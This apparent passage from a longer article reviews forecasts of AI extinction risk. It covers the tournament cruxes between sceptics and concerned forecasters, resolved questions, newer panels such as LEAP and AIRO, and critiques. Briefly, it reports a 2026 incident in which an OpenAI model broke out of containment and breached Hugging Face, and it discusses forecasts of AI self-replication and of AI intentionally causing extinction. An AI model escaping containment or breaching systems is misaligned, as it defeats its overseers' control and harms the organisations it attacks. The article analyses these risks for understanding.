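Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how the researchers calculated the effect. Blake, a sceptic, put existential catastrophe at 0.2% and would barely change this either way. Yael, who was in the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, and would go up to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and down to 19.4% if it did not. The gap between them, 22.7 percentage points at the start, would therefore grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19. Blake and Yael's combined estimate of the chance of a positive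 finding was 22%, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

which is about one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, a reduction of 5%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement.) Nearly all the expected agreement comes from the case where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of small probabilities. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So the median sceptic could not expect any single question to make them much more worried. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities, but thought such a finding very unlikely. The researchers also asked about each event separately, so they could not tell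 how far several surprises together would close the gap.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would change their estimates most if the XPT's superforecasters came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend) halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would not change in that case. Rosenberg and colleagues expected this question to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%, because the researchers would probably not change their minds and the concerned group would then become more worried.

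This shows how little either group trusted the other's judgement, but it probably isn't simple conformity. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. Some popular topics, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, had no effect on the median member of either group.

The estimates were not very reliable. Concerned participants spent ten minutes on whether AI would kill people in two separate and escalating incidents by 2030, and their median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on much the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting forecast. They also said new AI policies would hardly affect their views, yet three of them became less worried during the project because of the response from politicians and the public. The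 cruxes are a useful record of what each group thought important, but the finding that the best one would close only 5% of the gap is much less certain than it looks.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the two groups started from opposite assumptions. Sceptics tended to think of extinction as the end of a long chain of events, each of which might not happen, while concerned participants tended to think of survival that way. In an invented example, if extinction requires five independent steps with a 30% chance each, its probability is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five independent successes with a 90% chance each, its probability is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of extinction. Both calculations are correct, but they don't show which list of steps is right.

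The groups supported their assumptions with different historical evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that fears about technology, such as the Y2K computer bug, have often proved exaggerated. Concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour from AI systems before becoming much more worried.

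This seems the most convincing explanation for why months of debate achieved so little. People can exchange facts about AI quite easily, but persuading someone that a different part of history is the right comparison is much harder. The evidence is informal and consists mainly of the researchers' reading of what 22 people wrote and said. Personality may also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and early reviewers suggested that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences.

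### How much of the dispute is about timing

Both groups in the follow-up thought AI would probably outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Sceptics gave this a 90% chance and concerned participants 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

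Sceptics expected the long delay because they thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. Their median probability for this last outcome was about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Participants also forecast a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a fall of at least half in the world's population, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

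| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians, so the periods need not add up to the total.)

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups were therefore worried about AI but disagreed strongly about when it would be dangerous. This is true of bad outcomes in general but much less clearly true of extinction. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' medians for the three kinds of AI-caused extinction add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% for all bad outcomes. The concerned group's add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35%. The groups' similar totals for bad outcomes over the thousand years could easily hide a large disagreement about whether AI would ever kill everyone.

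The size of the gap also depended on who or what would cause the extinction. The median probability that people would deliberately use AI to wipe out humanity by 2100 was 0.03% among sceptics and 0.5% in the concerned group, about 17 times as high. For an AI doing so intentionally, the medians were 0.02% and 12%, a 600-fold difference. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals of their own, and a longer timeline would not resolve that disagreement.

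FRI also collected some evidence on timing. In a survey after the tournament, it asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered had given a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 during the tournament, and gave 1% for extinction on this assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

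The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was nine times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to six when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, and to little more than two when the forecast period was also extended by a century. This suggests that superforecasters expected AGI to arrive later and any extinction to follow it after a longer delay.

But the comparison is doubtful because the later question asked for the probability of human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. In the tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from all causes by 2100 were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the later answers. If participants took the question literally, the assumption of AGI may not have raised their forecasts at all.

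Many sceptics in the follow-up considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high to accept.

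## What resolved questions and newer forecasts show, 2025–2026

Some of the XPT's short-run questions now have answers, which can show whether either group was better at predicting AI. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released a study of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

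### Forecasts of AI progress

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities both groups had given to the results of four tests.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
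| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, domain experts had given a 24.6% probability to the AI benchmark results that occurred, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament closed.

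On each of the four tests, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so together they are probably not much stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI progress than any one of them alone. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of that view.

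Superforecasters later underestimated AI progress again. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts, many of them from an FRI panel to which he belongs. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest below the actual results, AI experts were somewhat closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds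 of other important open problems.

Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in this conclusion, though he says several of his own forecasts were also too low. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. They misjudged AI's capabilities more than the speed of its effects on the world, and the risk of extinction from AI depends on both.

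### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Superforecasters did poorly on the AI questions, but across all the resolved questions they had almost the same accuracy as domain experts. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Both groups expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred. Green hydrogen (made with renewable electricity) cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts did on both the climate and AI questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI.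 They may generally expect slow change rather than have special insight into either field.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This seriously limits what the results can show about extinction, because a forecast of no change has been correct about humanity's survival every year so far and would stay correct until the year of extinction.

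FRI found a large benefit from pooling forecasts. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did not beat the trend rule. For comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The benefit of pooling supports FRI's use of medians, but a median only cancels errors that point in different directions, so it couldn't correct the AI forecasts, where nearly everyone made the same mistake.

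Short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with long-run forecasts, which is the most important result for the dispute. FRI divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Earlier, the participants with the best reciprocal scores had given unusually low estimates of extinction risk, which might have been a reason to trust low estimates more. Participants who were accurate about real events showed no such pattern. With only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's score, so a modest relationship could exist without appearing in these data.

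None of the resolved questions tests the forecasts for natural causes. A few more years without a large asteroid strike or supereruption would not test them either, since that outcome is very likely under a forecast of either 0.0043% or 1% by 2100.

### From AI's abilities to extinction

A forecaster can be badly wrong about what AI will be able to do and still have a reasonable estimate of extinction risk. If only very advanced AI could kill everyone, then

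P(extinction from AI) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(extinction, if it arrives)

Suppose someone gives extinction from AI a 0.38% chance and advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. Their probability of extinction if advanced AI arrives must then be 0.76%, so learning that it is certain to arrive would only double their estimate. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 follow-up already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all fields by 2100, so certainty would have raised their estimate of extinction only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

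But if AI arrives early, there is less time to make it safe, which could raise the second probability too. Some evidence suggests that forecasters think this way. The superforecasters gave a higher extinction forecast when FRI told them to assume AGI by 2070, though this example is doubtful. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 FRI working paper, 46 biology and biosecurity experts gave a median yearly risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

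The best evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe as a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a May–June 2026 survey, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5%. It was 2% on the assumption that AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% on the assumption that AI could by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. News of rapid progress should therefore raise a forecast by a factor of two to five, depending on how much progress the forecaster already expected.

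Multiplying the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% by those factors would give roughly 0.8% to 1.9%, or about 180 to 440 times their figure for natural causes. This is only an illustration, because the factors come from another group's answers about catastrophe, not extinction. But it suggests that correcting for AI progress could close a good part of the gap with the experts' 3%, even if the superforecasters accepted none of the experts' other arguments.

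### The 2023 cruxes so far

The most promising crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could survive and spread on their own. In July 2026, news emerged that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). That is much closer to the behaviour in the crux than anything the participants had seen in 2023. It does not settle the question, since breaking into one company's systems falls short of surviving independently outside the laboratory. Still, the incident should probably have raised the 1% chance that the median sceptic gave to such a finding.

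LEAP also asked about another crux, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. So superforecasters also expect AI to cause serious harm. They are more sceptical than experts only about the most extreme forms of harm, and even a disaster on this scale might not change their minds much.

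Governments have begun to intervene, as many sceptics expected. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LEAP's forecasters had just given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The American order did not count towards that forecast because the models had already been released. Either side can cite the order, since it shows that governments will act but may act late.

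The cruxes about other people's opinions are harder to check. The 2026 panel forecasts are about catastrophe, so they do not show whether superforecasters have become much more worried about extinction. At least one public statement gives no sign that alignment researchers have become less worried. In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. FRI could learn more by asking the original 22 participants the same questions again.

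### Questions due in 2030

One of the next XPT questions to resolve is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent machines since the 1990s, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would be much stronger evidence than a no, because it would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, whereas a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91). The result also depends on one man's opinion about a term that people define in different ways.

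Other AI questions due then ask for

- the date of the first publicly known advanced AI,
- spending on computer research and development in the United States,
- the share of adults in the labour force in OECD countries, and
- the share of US output that comes from software and information services.

The last two may be more informative than more test scores, because they measure how much AI has changed the economy. Outside AI, the questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. They also cover whether anyone has used nuclear weapons with significant casualties, and how many international health emergencies have killed at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

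FRI will then be able to check whether people who made accurate eight-year forecasts hold different views on extinction from those who didn't. The 2030 extinction questions will be almost useless for measuring accuracy, because both groups gave extinction such low probabilities that both would score almost perfectly if humanity survives.

### New estimates of catastrophe

FRI has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026. AIRO takes the median of probabilities from four leading models, initially GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and gives a forecast with a short explanation, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

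The AIRO and LEAP questions set the threshold at the death of about 10% of humanity, as do the XPT's questions about catastrophe. Forecasts on them are therefore comparable to the XPT's catastrophe forecasts, but not to its extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3%.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 9% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 12% (AI experts) | 20% (all experts) |
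| LEAP experts, 2026 | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 2026 | 12.3% | 19% |

(The XPT's totals for all causes are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.)

LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and AIRO's figures are 0.47% and 6%. The XPT's superforecasters had put the chance by 2030 at 0.01%, even though 2030 was then almost twice as far away.

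AI experts' median was 12% in the 2022 XPT and 5% in LEAP, but this doesn't show that they have become less worried, because the two projects surveyed different groups. The XPT's 32 AI experts were self-selected, while LEAP's panel is about ten times larger and draws on a wider range of people. LEAP's lower figure supports the suspicion that the XPT's experts were unusually worried for their profession, although LEAP members also spend less time on each question. Surveying the same people again gives better evidence of whether they have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes LEAP's first survey of this kind, which repeated a question from the summer of 2025.

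AIRO's 12.3% is very close to the XPT experts' 12%, but this is weak confirmation because models that search the web can find the XPT's results and the arguments about them. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. FRI's main reason for taking the forecasts seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions in July 2026. That result doesn't settle the old question of whether skill on short-run questions carries over to rare events decades away.

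Like the human forecasters, AI models have underestimated AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters of both kinds have done so every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. He adds that some experts see nothing unusual in this record. They could be right if one unexpectedly fast trend caused most of the misses, but AIRO's forecasts may still be too low.

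None of these forecasts gives a new ratio of AI risk to risk from natural causes. LEAP's experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow, but the rest includes nuclear war and pandemics as well as asteroids and volcanoes.

### The *Lancet* list and other headline figures

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that a medical journal had ranked 17 threats to humanity. McIntyre's *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (2026) is misleading even in its title. The list comes from a *Lancet* commission on threats to health. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) explains that the commission measured most of them by how many years of healthy life better policies could save by 2100. Obesity came first on that measure. The commission separately named two threats that could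 cause extinction: malicious AI, and nuclear war followed by famine.

The commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off the list because they were so unlikely to strike this century. This agrees with the XPT's ranking of AI above natural causes but is not new evidence for that ranking. The commission gave probabilities of extinction from AI of 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists. Anderson traced these figures to the XPT, which the commission's report does not name. The commission applied them to the malicious use of AI, but the XPT's forecasters also considered AI that acts against people's wishes.

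Another 2026 survey used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts thought 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The XPT's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, so these figures are almost no help in judging the XPT's forecasts.

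Even FRI has confused such definitions. In its post on AIRO, it says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 25% chance of human extinction. Anderson quotes the same estimate as a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that people survive.

### Harford's criticism

The economist Tim Harford thinks that people should spend less time exchanging these numbers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that Tetlock made forecasting more rigorous by asking precise questions and waiting for the answers, which is not much use when the question is whether everyone will die. He suspects that many estimates serve mainly to attract attention, and that they distract people from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. (He also gives AIRO's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as under 5%, where FRI's launch post has 6%. The weekly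 updates may explain the difference.)

Harford also objects that even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want that power in mainframes. Laptops and games consoles took much of the market. Similarly, a government could not learn from a correct probability of extinction which AI systems to regulate or how.

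This argument works well against bare numbers, such as a single percentage in a social media post, but it is less convincing against the XPT, whose participants also had to explain their forecasts and answer the other side's objections. Comparing the numbers showed that the two groups agreed about natural causes and disagreed about AI. The follow-up then traced much of that disagreement to timing and to whether AI would develop dangerous goals. The tournament also considered other dangers, and its superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one, which would have been hard to show without probabilities for both.

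Harford sees some value in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters because people can check them against events. Accurate forecasts of incidents that kill a thousand people would not prove that a forecast of extinction was right. But if forecasters kept underestimating these smaller incidents, that would be a good reason to distrust their low estimates for larger ones.
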